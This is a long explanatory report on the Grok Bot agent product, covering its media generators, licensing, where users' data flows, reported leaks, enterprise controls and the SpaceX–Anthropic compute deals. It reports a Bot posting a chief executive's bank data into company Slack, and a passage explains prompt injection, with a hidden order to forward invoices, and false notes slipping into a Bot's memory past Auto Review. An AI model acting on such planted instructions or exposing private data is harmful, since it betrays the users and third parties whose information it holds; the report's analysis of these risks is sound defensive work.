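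Checking the soundtrack is harder than checking the pictures. Grok 4.7 can look at the cover and still frames from the clips, but it doesn't accept audio. Other software could measure the song's length or transcribe its lyrics, but the Bot couldn't judge from either whether the tune suits a café, so the owner should listen to it before publishing.

The owner could divide the work among several Bots. Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* recommends making one Bot responsible for each stage, and a group chat can hold two to six Bots. Messages a Bot sends to a group contain only text, so if another Bot has to review the cover, the Bot that made it should send the image directly. Otherwise, the reviewer may judge a description instead of the image.

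### What happened to Grok Imagine

SpaceXSI already had its own image and video generator, Grok Imagine, when Musk named Midjourney. In March, after OpenAI said it would discontinue its video product Sora, Musk had promised to invest more in Grok Imagine, writing, "We are doubling down." Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI ‘Doubling Down’ on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026) described this as an attempt to use the opening OpenAI had left.

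Users had already made sexualized images of real people, including children, with Grok Imagine without their consent, which led to investigations and to bans in several countries. In January, Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that Grok had begun telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. The separate Grok app still let users do both for free.

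Development continued through the summer. The announcements listed on xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0* page include a video model that accepts reference images and voices, followed by Imagine Image 2.0 on August 7. The developer notes record a few more image features on August 28. From then until mid-November, the only Imagine entries are about retiring an older image model.

The company can easily replace a generator without developers having to change their software, as it did when it retired that model. Since November 2, it has sent requests for the older model to Image 2.0 at its low-quality setting, for a lower price. Some developers receive the new model's name with each response, but Grok Bot's users don't.

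In November SpaceXSI laid off around 60 people who had worked on Grok Imagine, most of its team, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. TMTPost's November 13 news brief, *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*, adds that a few employees stayed to maintain the product and that users could still access it. The product's future was uncertain without a dedicated team.

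Sources differ on where the resources went. Those behind TMTPost's brief say the company was concentrating on coding tools and Grok Bot, while Udinmwen (2026), in *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*, links the sidelining of Grok Imagine to SpaceX's business of renting computing power to Anthropic and Google. Both accounts could be true. Layoffs alone free few chips while the product keeps running, but training fewer new versions would free many more, which SpaceX could use for Grok Bot or rent out.

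Musk may have mentioned Midjourney to prepare for replacing Grok Imagine, but the only evidence is the timing of the layoffs. The developer notes still listed Grok Imagine as an option on November 13, and six days later the Grok Bot help page still described image and video creation. If Grok Imagine makes those videos, Grok Bot depends on a product that has lost most of its developers, and its output could fall behind that of other generators even if nothing breaks.

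### Who may use the results

Before using the video in an advertisement, the café owner needs to know whose terms apply. Someone who signs up with Midjourney or Suno accepts that company's terms. If SpaceXSI calls the service on the owner's behalf, the owner has a contract with SpaceXSI, and the right to use the result commercially depends partly on what SpaceXSI has negotiated.

In 2025 Midjourney let users own the images they made as far as the law allowed, but required companies with more than $1 million in annual revenue to buy one of its higher plans. Suno allowed commercial use of songs made on a paid plan and only noncommercial use of songs made on its free plan. A Grok Bot subscriber may have no plan with either company, and neither the FAQ nor the files page explains which of these conditions, if any, would apply to images and songs made through Grok Bot.

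The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control over an AI system's output to make that person its author. The café owner might therefore be free to play the jingle in an advertisement but unable to stop a rival from copying the tune. Copyright could still protect any lyrics the owner wrote.

Film studios and record labels have also challenged how the two companies built their generators. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, alleging that it had copied their films to train its models and produced images of their characters. Warner Bros. Discovery filed a similar suit that September. Midjourney argued that training on the films was fair use, an exception in US law that allows some copying without permission.

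The three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno in June 2024 for training on their recordings, which Suno argued was fair use. Warner settled in November 2025 and agreed to license its music, while Universal and Sony continued their case. Suno said it would introduce licensed models in 2026 and allow downloads only from paid accounts. That limit would matter for a service like Grok Bot, which needs the audio file to add a song to a video. This was the situation at the end of 2025, and later rulings or settlements could change it.

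The studios and labels sued the companies, not ordinary users, but a user who publishes a close copy of a protected character or song can also be liable, even if an AI model made it. Grok Bot offers some protection, since xAI says that naming trademarked characters, brands or real people often gets a request blocked. After a block, xAI advises users to describe the subject in their own words and try again. That helps when a filter has stopped a harmless request, but a description of a green ogre with trumpet-shaped ears could still produce Universal's Shrek. Users should therefore check the picture itself for a resemblance before publishing it.

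## Where a user's data goes

The back-end model that Grok Bot uses for a task determines which company receives the task's text. Since October, that company can be Anthropic as well as SpaceX's own AI business. A user's data can also end up in places other than the model provider, and the leaks that journalists reported in 2026 happened there.

### What a Bot can reach

Suppose the café owner's landlord has emailed a new lease. The owner has connected a Gmail account to Grok Bot and asks a Bot to summarize the lease and find the earliest date the owner can end it.

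The Bot can reach more than this document. It acts as the signed-in user, so it can search the rest of the mailbox. It can also use whatever the owner's other Bots have left on the shared computer, such as an open bank session. According to SpaceXSI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, last updated on November 23, this includes credentials for command-line programs.

Grok Bot fills in a saved login without showing it to the model. Once the account page opens, however, the Bot can read the balance and the list of payments.

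A Bot working in the app can see the number and security code of any card the owner saves in Vault, Grok Bot's store for logins and cards, so that it can type them at a checkout. An earlier, undated version of xAI's security page described a stricter arrangement, in which the Bot handed payment steps to the user. The owner can still keep the card number from the model by entering the card in a Secure Form, a box for secrets, and not saving it.

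### From the mailbox to the model

A model provider receives only the prompt, which is the input the software sends to the model. For the lease, the software sends prompts in several rounds.

Cursor's servers pick a model and send it a prompt with the owner's request. The prompt probably also contains the Bot's instructions and some of its memory, though the company has not published a full list. The model replies with a request to search the mailbox, and Cursor's servers run the search using the Gmail credential they hold.

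Results from a Gmail search go into the next prompt. In its description of a tool that lets large companies screen prompts, xAI confirms that a model request can include web pages and results from connected apps. A search for "lease" might find the landlord's email, an accountant's warning about cash and a lawyer's advice on negotiating. If the Bot opens all three to find the right one, the model provider receives all three.

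The Bot then reads the lease. Because an agent resends the history at each step, the provider may receive the same clauses several times. It is unclear whether Grok Bot can change models during a task. If it can, both SpaceXSI and Anthropic would receive the clauses when it switches from Grok 4.7 to Claude Opus 5.5.

Auto Review, the model that checks risky actions, may also receive a user's data. SpaceXSI holds an outgoing email for the user's approval if it has an attachment that Auto Review can't fully read, which implies that Auto Review reads other attachments. So if the owner asks the Bot to email the lease to a business partner, Auto Review, whose maker is undisclosed, may receive the document too.

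The shared computer is in the United States. xAI also offers a program that keeps the models' processing and storage there, which suggests that some of this work may otherwise happen in other countries.

### What stays behind

The summary appears in the conversation, which the app copies to all the owner's signed-in devices. By then, parts of the lease may be in four places:

| Place | What it may hold | How long |
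|---|---|---|
| Gmail | The email and the lease | Until the owner deletes them |
| Cursor's cloud | The conversation and the Bot's memory of the job | No fixed limit while the account is open |
| The shared computer | Any copy of the lease that the Bot saved | Until the owner removes it |
| The model provider | The prompts and the answers | Not kept, unless a safety check flags them |

Saved files stay on the computer's disk when it hibernates after sitting idle, after a reset, and after the Bot is deleted. To remove the lease, the owner has to delete it from the computer's workspace folder.

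If a user deletes the whole account, SpaceXSI promises in its FAQ to remove all data within 30 days, including chats, the cloud computer and connected apps. For a business customer with a data processing agreement (a contract on how Cursor handles the customer's data), the 30 days start when the customer sends written instructions after the service ends. Cursor makes daily encrypted backups of its main systems, and xAI's security page gives no separate period for deleting those backups.

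### The written rules

The company's main promises about data come from three help pages:

| Rule | Document | Last updated |
|---|---|---|
| Only providers on the sub-processor list can process a user's data | SpaceXSI's FAQ | November 12 |
| The Cursor account's settings decide whether a user has opted out of training | SpaceXSI's FAQ and SpaceXSI's privacy page | November 12 and 23 |
| Grok Bot does not support Legacy Privacy Mode | The same two pages | November 12 and 23 |
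| With Privacy Mode on, customers' data does not train models | xAI's security page | November 23 |
| Model providers do not keep prompts or outputs, but flagged data may be stored | xAI's security page | November 23 |

Grok Bot has to store data in the cloud, so it can't work with Cursor's Legacy Privacy Mode, which customers can choose to keep their code out of storage. It does work with the current Privacy Mode, but that setting mainly limits what companies do with the data, not whether Cursor stores it.

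Whether providers keep a user's data may depend on Privacy Mode. In one place on its security page, xAI promises unconditionally that providers keep nothing, but beside the page's diagram it promises this only "with Privacy Mode on". For a user who cares about retention, turning the setting on is safer than relying on the broader promise.

The exception lets providers store any data their abuse checks flag so that someone can investigate it, and xAI doesn't give a time limit. An ordinary lease is unlikely to be flagged, but a fraud investigator's case notes might be.

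Storing prompts is separate from training on them, but a provider that keeps no prompts can't train on them later. The training setting therefore matters most for SpaceX's own AI business, which makes models and stores the user's conversations.

Anthropic's terms may also differ from one model to another. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began keeping those models' user data for 30 days to support its safety work. It did so even though several large customers had agreements that it would keep none of their data.

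The report covers neither Opus 5.5 nor Grok Bot, so it is not evidence that Anthropic keeps the café owner's lease. But xAI's promise relies on "existing provider agreements", and Anthropic made an exception to such agreements for certain models. If Grok Bot moved a task from Opus 5.5 to a model with 30-day retention, the owner would not know the terms had changed.

### Which companies are on the list

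Anthropic is almost certainly on the sub-processor list. SpaceXSI's FAQ names Opus 5.5 and, in the same answer, says that only providers on the list process data. Cursor's entry in the Slack app directory also lists Anthropic as a source of its language models, along with OpenAI, xAI and Google's Gemini, and gives their retention setting as zero. Anthropic could be missing from the list only if SpaceXSI bought access to Claude through another company, such as a cloud provider.

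The list had a similar set of model companies before SpaceX bought Cursor. When Willison (2025) described it in *Cursor* in May 2025, it also included cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, a company called Fireworks that ran Cursor's own models, and a database service called turbopuffer. So even a task handled only by SpaceXSI's own models may pass through other companies' machines.

Midjourney and Suno are not confirmed to be on the list. Their absence from the Slack entry and Willison's description is only weak evidence that they aren't, because Slack's form covers language models and Willison wrote 17 months before Musk's announcement. Cursor publishes the current list on its trust center, the site where it posts security documents, so a user can check for both names there before sending a private photo or unreleased lyrics.

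ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, quotes Cursor's privacy policy as offering the list for commercial uses in which Cursor handles data on a customer's behalf. SpaceXSI's promise in the FAQ has no such restriction, but someone who uses Grok Bot only for private email may have a weaker claim under the contract.

Readers could also check the wrong list, because SpaceXSI has a separate one for its own business services. In a data processing addendum that took effect on September 22, SpaceXSI (2026) promises customers 15 days' notice before adding a company to that list. Under the addendum, customers may submit personal data only through a version of the API that stores nothing. Grok Bot has to store data, so a customer bound by that rule would break it by letting a Bot read a mailbox. Cursor's list is the relevant one because the earlier version of xAI's security page links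 to Cursor's data processing agreement instead of SpaceXSI's addendum.

### A chief executive's bank data

The best-known leak from Grok Bot itself became public on the day of Musk's announcement. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, reports that Grok Bot showed colleagues the bank balances and spending of Shane Mac, a technology chief executive. Mac had connected Grok Bot to a bank account, and Ancell attributes the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer.

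A user's private data can leak without anyone breaking in. For example, one Bot might sign in to the user's bank to track spending. Another, which posts updates in Slack, might then find the open session or a saved file and include the numbers in an update. The user has allowed what each Bot does, but meant to keep the numbers private.

The data went to Slack and not to a model provider's systems, so routing to other companies did not cause the leak. The article appeared about five hours after Musk's post, so the leak may have happened before any customer had Claude in Grok Bot. The choice of model could still have mattered, since a more careful model might have asked before posting someone's bank balance, but Ancell's reporting does not show which model was running.

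An "Ask first" rule for posting in Slack would help prevent a repeat, and signing out of the bank would be even safer. SpaceXSI's approval requests can now include a warning that an action shares data outside the chat. Team Bots need extra care because the apps, files and secrets that their owner adds also work in every teammate's chat.

If a Bot posts something private, the user has limited recourse. Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* make customers responsible for what their Bots do, including actions that result from a failure to use the available safeguards. Cursor accepts liability for a Bot's actions only if its own gross negligence or willful misconduct directly caused the loss. The terms leave Cursor's separate obligations on personal data in place.

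### The Grok Build uploads

In July, about a month before Grok Bot opened to the public, a security researcher found that the coding tool Grok Build was sending whole code repositories (all the files of a software project) to online storage controlled by SpaceXAI. In one test described by Axios, the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes, about 26,000 times the 192 kilobytes the task needed.

The uploads appeared to stop soon after the researcher published, without users installing an update, so SpaceXAI had probably changed something on its servers. Musk promised that all user data uploaded before then would be "completely and utterly deleted". The company also said it never kept code from customers with zero-retention agreements.

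Deletion doesn't fully undo such an upload. A repository may contain passwords and API keys, which their owners have to replace in case someone has copied them. Axios also noted that nobody outside the company knew how many users were affected or whether anyone had opened the files, and customers couldn't independently confirm the deletion. According to Tech Dev Notes, xAI added a section to its security FAQ on July 28 about how zero retention works in Grok Build, which privacy controls users have and when the tool asks for consent to keep data.

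On November 11, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking* that Grok Build was exposing a large amount of confidential data, and blamed its default options. Like the July report, this one came before the Cursor app took the name Grok Build, so it concerns the original coding agent.

Neither case involved Grok Bot's router. In July the data went to SpaceXAI's own storage, and in November the reported cause was a set of defaults that would apply whichever model did the work. The July case weakens one argument against routing, that data is safer if it stays with SpaceX, because a first-party tool sent far more data than the task required.

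### The Irish regulator's request

The café owner can decide whether to use Grok Bot, but the landlord, whose name, terms and signature are in the lease, has no say and may never learn that a Bot read it. This concern was behind a request from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead European Union privacy regulator for many global technology companies.

EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) relays a POLITICO report that the Commission had asked X to stop training AI models on information gathered through Grok Bot. According to that report, X had trained on material about other people and confirmed that it had suspended the practice.

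Sources differ on which product this concerned. Gerke's *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* describes it as training the Grok AI on personal data from X, which sounds more like two earlier disputes. *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (Data Protection Commission, 2024) announced that X would suspend its use of Europeans' public posts from May 7 to August 1, 2024, to train Grok. In April 2025, the regulator opened a formal inquiry into the use of such posts (Data Protection Commission, 2025).

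Grok Bot is the more likely subject of the November request. EconoTimes names it, and both reports concern data about third parties, which fits an agent that reads other people's emails better than a person's own public posts. Grok Bot's privacy settings belong to Cursor, so it is less clear why the request went to X. It may have gone there because the Commission already supervised X's Irish company. Grok Bot also works inside X's chat service, so the request could have concerned only that version.

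The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on December 4, reports that several companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained through agents and have now committed not to. The regulator considers such training a breach of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The statement does not name the companies, as Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* also notes. X may be one of them, but the statement refers to companies that "had originally planned" the training, whereas POLITICO reported that X had already done it.

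The Cursor setting for opting out records the account holder's choice, so a landlord who emailed the user but has no account can't opt out. Under the Grok Bot terms, the mailbox's owner declares that they have the authority to connect it, but nobody asks the people who wrote to it for their consent.

The dispute is about training, so even if X keeps its promise, Grok Bot can still send the landlord's lease to Anthropic for a summary.

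### What routing adds to the risk

The shared computer determines how much one mistaken or manipulated Bot can reach, and that danger would be the same if Grok Bot used only Grok models. Adding outside providers creates a separate risk, because more companies receive prompts.

Suppose the café owner gives Grok Bot 300 private documents a year, and that each provider has a 1 percent chance of leaking everything it received. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the providers keep every document:

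| Who receives the documents | Chance of at least one leak | Average number of leaked copies per year |
|---|---|---|
| One provider receives all 300 | 1% | 3 |
| Three providers receive 100 each | About 3% | 3 |
| Three providers receive 200 each, because every task switches model once | About 3% | 6 |

Splitting the work among three providers makes at least one leak more likely, but each leak would expose less data. The average amount leaked rises only if the same document goes to more than one provider, so it matters whether Grok Bot switches models during a task. If providers really keep nothing, all these numbers should be much lower, since there would be little stored text to leak.

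The two risks can also combine. In a prompt injection attack, a web page or email contains hidden instructions for an AI agent, such as an order to forward every invoice to a stranger. Some models are more likely to obey than others, so routing could make an attack easier or harder. What the attacker can get depends on the mailbox, files and logins the Bot can reach. xAI marks outside content as untrusted before a model reads it, but acknowledges that its defenses don't remove the risk.

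Routing has also become harder to trace. xAI told customers in the earlier version of its security page that their usage records showed which model had served each request, including when it was a replacement model. The records no longer show this. If Anthropic announced a breach, the café owner couldn't tell from them whether Claude had processed the lease.

The owner can limit what a Bot can reach by signing out of the bank, deleting old files and disconnecting apps that no Bot needs. The owner has much less control over which companies receive the data, because users can't steer a request away from a particular model. They can black out names and amounts before handing over a document. A lease that no outside model provider may see should be kept out of Grok Bot and the mailbox connected to it.

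## What a company can control

A company has many more settings for Grok Bot than the café owner does. Its administrators can decide who uses Bots, which sites and apps the Bots can reach, and which actions need a person's approval. They can't choose the model, and they can no longer look up which one did the work.

Most of the settings come only with the Enterprise plan, which a company arranges with a Cursor account team. Smaller companies on the self-serve Teams plan get a few of them. xAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises*, last updated on November 12, describes where each one starts:

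| Control | Plan | Starting position |
|---|---|---|
| Switching Grok Bot on or off | Enterprise | Off |
| Limits on which sites Bots can reach | Enterprise | No limits |
| Forcing members to keep Auto Review on | Enterprise | Off |
| Recording what Bots do | Enterprise | Off |
| Letting Bots start cloud agents | Teams and Enterprise | Allowed |
| Letting Bots work on members' own computers | Teams and Enterprise | Each member decides |

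A company that switches Grok Bot on and changes nothing else therefore gives its Bots a lot of freedom.

### Who can use it

xAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) announced the large-company version on September 3 with two weeks of free usage. Companies could invite their whole staff, including people without a paid seat. An administrator can open Grok Bot to everyone or only to certain groups. Switching it off later blocks the members but leaves their cloud computers in place, along with any files on them.

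On self-serve Teams, every member has Grok Bot from the start, and the administrator has no switch to turn it off. It stays off only for teams that use Legacy Privacy Mode or an old plan that charges per request. A small firm still deciding whether to allow Grok Bot may already have employees using it.

By default, people in the company's Slack workspace can also use Slack to access a Team Bot that a colleague has shared with the whole organization, even if they don't belong to the Cursor team. Administrators can turn off this access.

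### What Bots can reach

An Enterprise administrator can restrict members' cloud computers to a list of approved sites or block up to 50 sites. xAI calls blocking "best effort" because a Bot can still reach a blocked site through its IP address.

By default, the list of permitted sites doesn't apply to connected apps. Cursor's servers contact most of these apps directly, so a Bot can open Google Drive through its connector even if Google Drive isn't on the list. To prevent this, the administrator has to turn on a separate setting that extends the list to connected apps. If the administrator blocks only the Google Drive connector, a Bot can still open the Google Drive website in its browser.

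These limits don't affect which model is used, because prompts also leave from Cursor's servers. If a company blocked Anthropic's website, its Bots couldn't open the site, but Cursor could still send their prompts to Claude.

Administrators can give different groups different settings, but except for the network limits, a group's setting can only loosen the company-wide setting, not tighten it. If one department needs strict rules, the company has to apply them to everyone and then relax them for the other departments.

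### Auto Review

Auto Review, the separate model that checks a Bot's actions before they run, is on by default, but members can turn it off. Cursor's early, undated *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* advised administrators to ask members to leave it on. Enterprise administrators can now lock it on and add company-wide rules, such as requiring a Bot to ask before any payment or external email. The rules apply only while the lock is on.

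The lock matters most for Team Bots, because without it they run with no Auto Review in chats where nobody can answer an approval request.

According to SpaceXSI, Auto Review treats only the user's own messages as instructions, so it shouldn't count an order hidden in a supplier's email as something the user wanted. But the reviewer is a model and can make mistakes. It also doesn't review changes to a Bot's memory, so a false note from a web page could be saved there and influence later work.

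Administrators on both plans can also write Team Rules, such as "Bots must never move company data to personal accounts." These rules guide the Bot's model but don't block any actions, and one model may follow a rule more reliably than another.

Grok Bot's Auto Review uses an undisclosed model. Cursor's code editor has a feature of the same name that runs on Claude 4.5 Haiku or GPT-5.4 Mini, according to Cursor's *Model and Integration Management*. Grok Bot may use one of these models too, in which case Anthropic or OpenAI could receive details of a task even when a Grok model does the work.

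### Screening prompts

Enterprise companies can also use a beta feature called inference hooks to inspect what Grok Bot sends to models. Before a model runs, Cursor sends the request to a server that the company or its security vendor operates. That server checks the text, perhaps for a client's name or a bank account number, and allows or denies the request.

A new hook starts in a trial mode that records what it would have denied but blocks nothing. Even after the company turns on blocking, the hook checks only what goes into the model, so it won't stop a Bot from deleting the wrong file. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* describes a similar feature for Claude Enterprise that runs the same check when Claude calls a tool.

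### Logs and usage records

The audit log covers administration, such as who created a Bot or changed a member's access. To see what Bots did, an Enterprise company has to turn on Action Recording. It records each tool call, the decision to allow or refuse it, the commands the Bot ran and the web pages it opened.

The record of a Bot's actions leaves out their content. If a Bot sends a customer the wrong price list, the record can show that the Bot sent a message and whether a person approved it, but not the text of the message or the name of the file.

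Cursor keeps these records for 90 days, so a company that expects a yearly audit should export them to its own systems. An earlier, undated version of xAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises* also described an export of users' prompts and the Bots' replies, but the November version doesn't mention this export.

The usage page separates Grok Bot's spending from that of other products, but not by model.

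### How two promises changed

Cursor's Enterprise customers can set an allowlist of the models their staff may use. In the code editor, new models stay unavailable until the company opts in. With Grok Bot, the allowlist never gave companies firm control, and it no longer has any effect.

On its first page for teams, Cursor said that Grok Bot would follow the allowlist by default, though it didn't guarantee this, and that usage analytics would show which model had served each request. The page probably dates from late August or the first days of September, since Cursor describes Grok Bot there as part of every paid Cursor plan but tells large companies to ask their account team for access.

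xAI's security page later made the same promises. Tech Dev Notes, which tracks changes to xAI's documentation, recorded that page's first appearance on September 3.

| Document | Date | Does Grok Bot follow the allowlist? | Can the company see the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's first teams page | Probably late August or early September | By default, without a guarantee | Yes, in usage analytics |
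| xAI's earlier security page | September 3 at the earliest | By default, without a guarantee | Yes, in usage analytics |
| SpaceXSI's FAQ | November 12 | No | No |
| xAI's current security page | November 23 | No | No |

On October 10, The Stochastic Parrot found a Cursor help article that said Grok Bot doesn't show which model it uses, while the security page still said usage analytics would show it. Both could have been accurate if the app hid the model from users but a dashboard showed it to administrators. By November 12, SpaceXSI had ruled out showing the model in either place. It had also made clear that a team's list of blocked models doesn't apply to Grok Bot, and that a company can't route users to or away from a particular model.

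In the November 12 version of xAI's *Grok Bot security FAQ*, the answer to whether a company can restrict Grok Bot's models begins with "No." Cursor's current copy, which is undated, gives the same answer. Reviewers may still find older copies, such as an early xAI version that warns only that enforcement isn't guaranteed. Those older copies are also undated, so a company should rely on a page that shows when SpaceXSI last updated it.

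The two old promises were more useful together. A company couldn't be sure that Grok Bot would follow its allowlist, but it could check afterward which models Grok Bot had used, and complain or stop using the product. Now it can't prevent Grok Bot from using a model or detect when it has.

SpaceXSI has removed what control companies had over models, but it gave them more control over their data between the earlier pages and the November ones. The xAI security page that promised model names also said that customers couldn't screen prompts or set their own deletion periods, and that Cursor's program for keeping data in the United States didn't cover Grok Bot by default. Large customers can now get all three controls.

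### A contract that rules out Anthropic

Suppose an accounting firm on the Enterprise plan keeps the books for a hotel chain whose contract forbids the firm to send the chain's data to Anthropic. The firm wants to use Grok Bot for its other clients.

| Setting | Effect on the hotel chain's data |
|---|---|
| An allowlist without Claude | Keeps Claude out of the code editor, but not out of Grok Bot |
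| Privacy Mode | Prevents training on the data, but Anthropic can still receive it |
| US data residency | Limits where processing happens, not which company does it |
| Blocking Anthropic's website | Doesn't stop Cursor from sending prompts to Claude |
| Group access | Can withhold Grok Bot from the staff who handle the hotel accounts |
| Limits on sites and connected apps | Can keep Bots out of the system that holds the hotel files |
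| Inference hooks | Can stop prompts that contain the chain's name or account numbers |

Only the last three settings help, because they keep the data away from every model. The firm should combine them, since each has gaps. Withholding Grok Bot from the hotel team doesn't stop someone in another department from pasting in a hotel spreadsheet. A hook would catch the spreadsheet if it names the chain, but might miss a table of room revenue with no names in it. The firm should also keep Bots out of video calls, where a colleague's Bot could transcribe a conversation with the client.

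The firm can't rely on Grok Bot sending requests to Claude only rarely, because a single one is enough to break the contract. If each request has an independent one-in-twenty chance of going to Claude, the chance that none of 50 requests goes there is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent.

Cloud agents only partly solve this problem. An employee can name a permitted model for the agent, as HarryMunro learned, but the Bot has to read the request first, and its own model could be Claude. An employee who wants a program written for the hotel chain can avoid this by starting the agent directly in Cursor and choosing a permitted model there.

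xAI's advice to companies whose contracts restrict sub-processors is to contact their account team. The firm should ask for a written commitment that no hotel data will go to Anthropic. The commitment needs to cover Auto Review, the helpers a Bot starts and any replacement model, not just the Bot's main model. The firm should also ask how SpaceXSI would prove it, since the usage records won't. If SpaceXSI can't make that commitment, the firm can keep the hotel data away from Grok Bot with the settings above, ask the client for permission, or leave the product off.

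A firm on self-serve Teams can't screen prompts, restrict sites or withhold Grok Bot from one department. If it still uses Legacy Privacy Mode, it can keep Grok Bot off for everyone by staying in that mode. Otherwise it has to move to Enterprise, leave Cursor or trust its employees to follow instructions about using it.

### When a company needs to know the model

Companies without such a contract may still need to know which model did a job. Suppose a firm's Bots process 400 invoices in a month and get 12 wrong, an error rate of 3 percent. If one model handled 100 of the invoices and made 11 of the mistakes, its error rate was 11 percent, while the other models made one mistake in the remaining 300. If the firm knew which model processed each invoice, it could see that one model made most of the mistakes and ask SpaceXSI to stop using it for invoices. Otherwise, the firm may waste time rewriting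 its instructions.

If a company repeats a job in Grok Bot and gets a better result the next day, the improvement alone doesn't show whether the same model or a different one produced it. The company could measure how often one known model fails by running the job twenty times, but Grok Bot's mix of models might change during the test.

In an audit, a firm could not identify which company received the data. If a client asks who processed its payroll in March, Action Recording could show that a Bot opened the payroll system, assuming the firm had turned the feature on and exported the records. The sub-processor list would show which companies might have received the prompts. Neither would show which one did, so the firm would have to name every model provider on the list.

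Companies can reduce the problem by saving the sources a Bot used, its finished work and the name of the person who approved that work. These records are often enough to find and correct an error. Companies should also be careful with automatic deletion, which can remove a Bot's messages, including the only copy of what it wrote, after as little as 30 days.

### The case for hiding the choice

An office worker who wants invoices sorted may not know whether Opus 5.5 or Grok 4.7 would sort them better, and shouldn't have to learn. SpaceXSI can also replace a model that fails or gets worse without asking each customer to change a setting.

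Strict lists of models can cause failures. In Cursor's editor, a company that blocks both models that Auto-review uses also disables Auto-review, a safety check, perhaps without meaning to. A Grok Bot allowlist with only one model would leave every Bot idle whenever that model was down.

Suppliers can also withdraw access to their models. The market research firm IDC (2026) discusses a dispute between OpenAI and Cursor and the risk that a customer could use outputs from a supplier's models to help train a competing model. If a supplier cut off Grok Bot for that reason, SpaceXSI could immediately move the work to other models without waiting for thousands of administrators to approve a replacement.

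Having a single vendor is also convenient. When a Bot makes a mistake, the customer complains to one company, which can't refer the customer to Anthropic or Midjourney. But the Grok Bot terms make customers responsible for most of what their Bots do, so having one vendor helps more with technical support than with recovering losses.

These are good reasons not to make ordinary users pick a model, but weaker ones for keeping the model's name from administrators, because logging the name afterward doesn't slow the router down or stop SpaceXSI from replacing models. Letting companies exclude a provider leaves fewer replacements when a model fails, but a company with a contract to honor might gladly accept that.

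### How Replit and GitHub handle it

Replit, whose agent builds software from written descriptions, lets a company's administrators disable providers and models. According to Replit's *Enterprise model controls*, its automatic router can't select the disabled ones. The accounting firm could turn off Anthropic and still let Replit choose among the rest. These limits apply to a whole workspace, so the firm would need a separate workspace for staff who may use Claude.

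GitHub sells Copilot, a coding assistant that offers models from several companies. GitHub's *Enterprise teams model policy targeting in public preview* (2026) describes how a company can give different teams different models. An employee who gets a model through one team can use it everywhere. Cursor combines team and group allowlists in the same way. Under these rules, an accountant who works on the hotel books and also belongs to a team with access to Claude could use Claude for the hotel work, unless the firm removed the accountant from that team or ended the team's access to Claude.

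## SpaceX and Anthropic as rivals, suppliers and customers

SpaceX buys Claude from Anthropic for Grok Bot, but Anthropic was already a much bigger customer of SpaceX. Anthropic has rented computing capacity in SpaceX's data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, since May 2026. Both companies disclosed the price when they prepared to list their shares. Neither has published what SpaceX pays for Claude, and there is no public sign that one arrangement depends on the other.

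### What Anthropic rents

On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, the older of the two Memphis data centers. That gave it more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Verdict's *Anthropic secures SpaceX deal* reports that Tom Brown, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of computing, later announced an extension to the second data center, Colossus II.

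SpaceX disclosed the price on May 20 in its application to list its shares. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in May and June, for a total of nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

The two companies then enlarged the deal at least once. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what each company told the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, adds a figure from a draft of Anthropic's prospectus.

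| Document | Monthly payment | Most that Anthropic could pay | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's final prospectus, June 12 | $1.25 billion | About $44–46 billion | Early November 2026 |
| Draft of Anthropic's prospectus, reported in September | Not reported | $84.5 billion | Three months after notice |
| Anthropic's prospectus, October 26 | About $3.1 billion from December | $120.5 billion | Early April 2027 for one agreement, end of May for the other |

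The $120.5 billion is a maximum. If Anthropic gave notice on both agreements as early as it could, it would pay at most $18.6 billion from December through May, six months at the full rate. SpaceX's own accounts also show a lower figure. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the cloud agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter carried $14.1 billion in contracted sales, although Anthropic's deal alone was supposed to bring in about $45 billion. SpaceX probably counted only the part that customers couldn't cancel.

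Even so, Anthropic quickly became SpaceX's largest source of revenue. SpaceX's filings attribute 19.5 percent of its second-quarter revenue and 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue to an unnamed "Customer B". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, cites a Bloomberg report that Customer B is Anthropic and that it now brings in more revenue than the US government.

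Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person, but the payment figures are consistent with its report. Customer B paid about $5.0 billion in the third quarter, or $1.68 billion a month. Cape Fear Advisors notes that this is between the June and December rates, as expected if SpaceX was still delivering more capacity each month.

### What SpaceX buys

According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX has filed ten notices of important events since its prospectus, and the only major agreement among them is the Cursor merger. A contract for Claude may have been too small to report.

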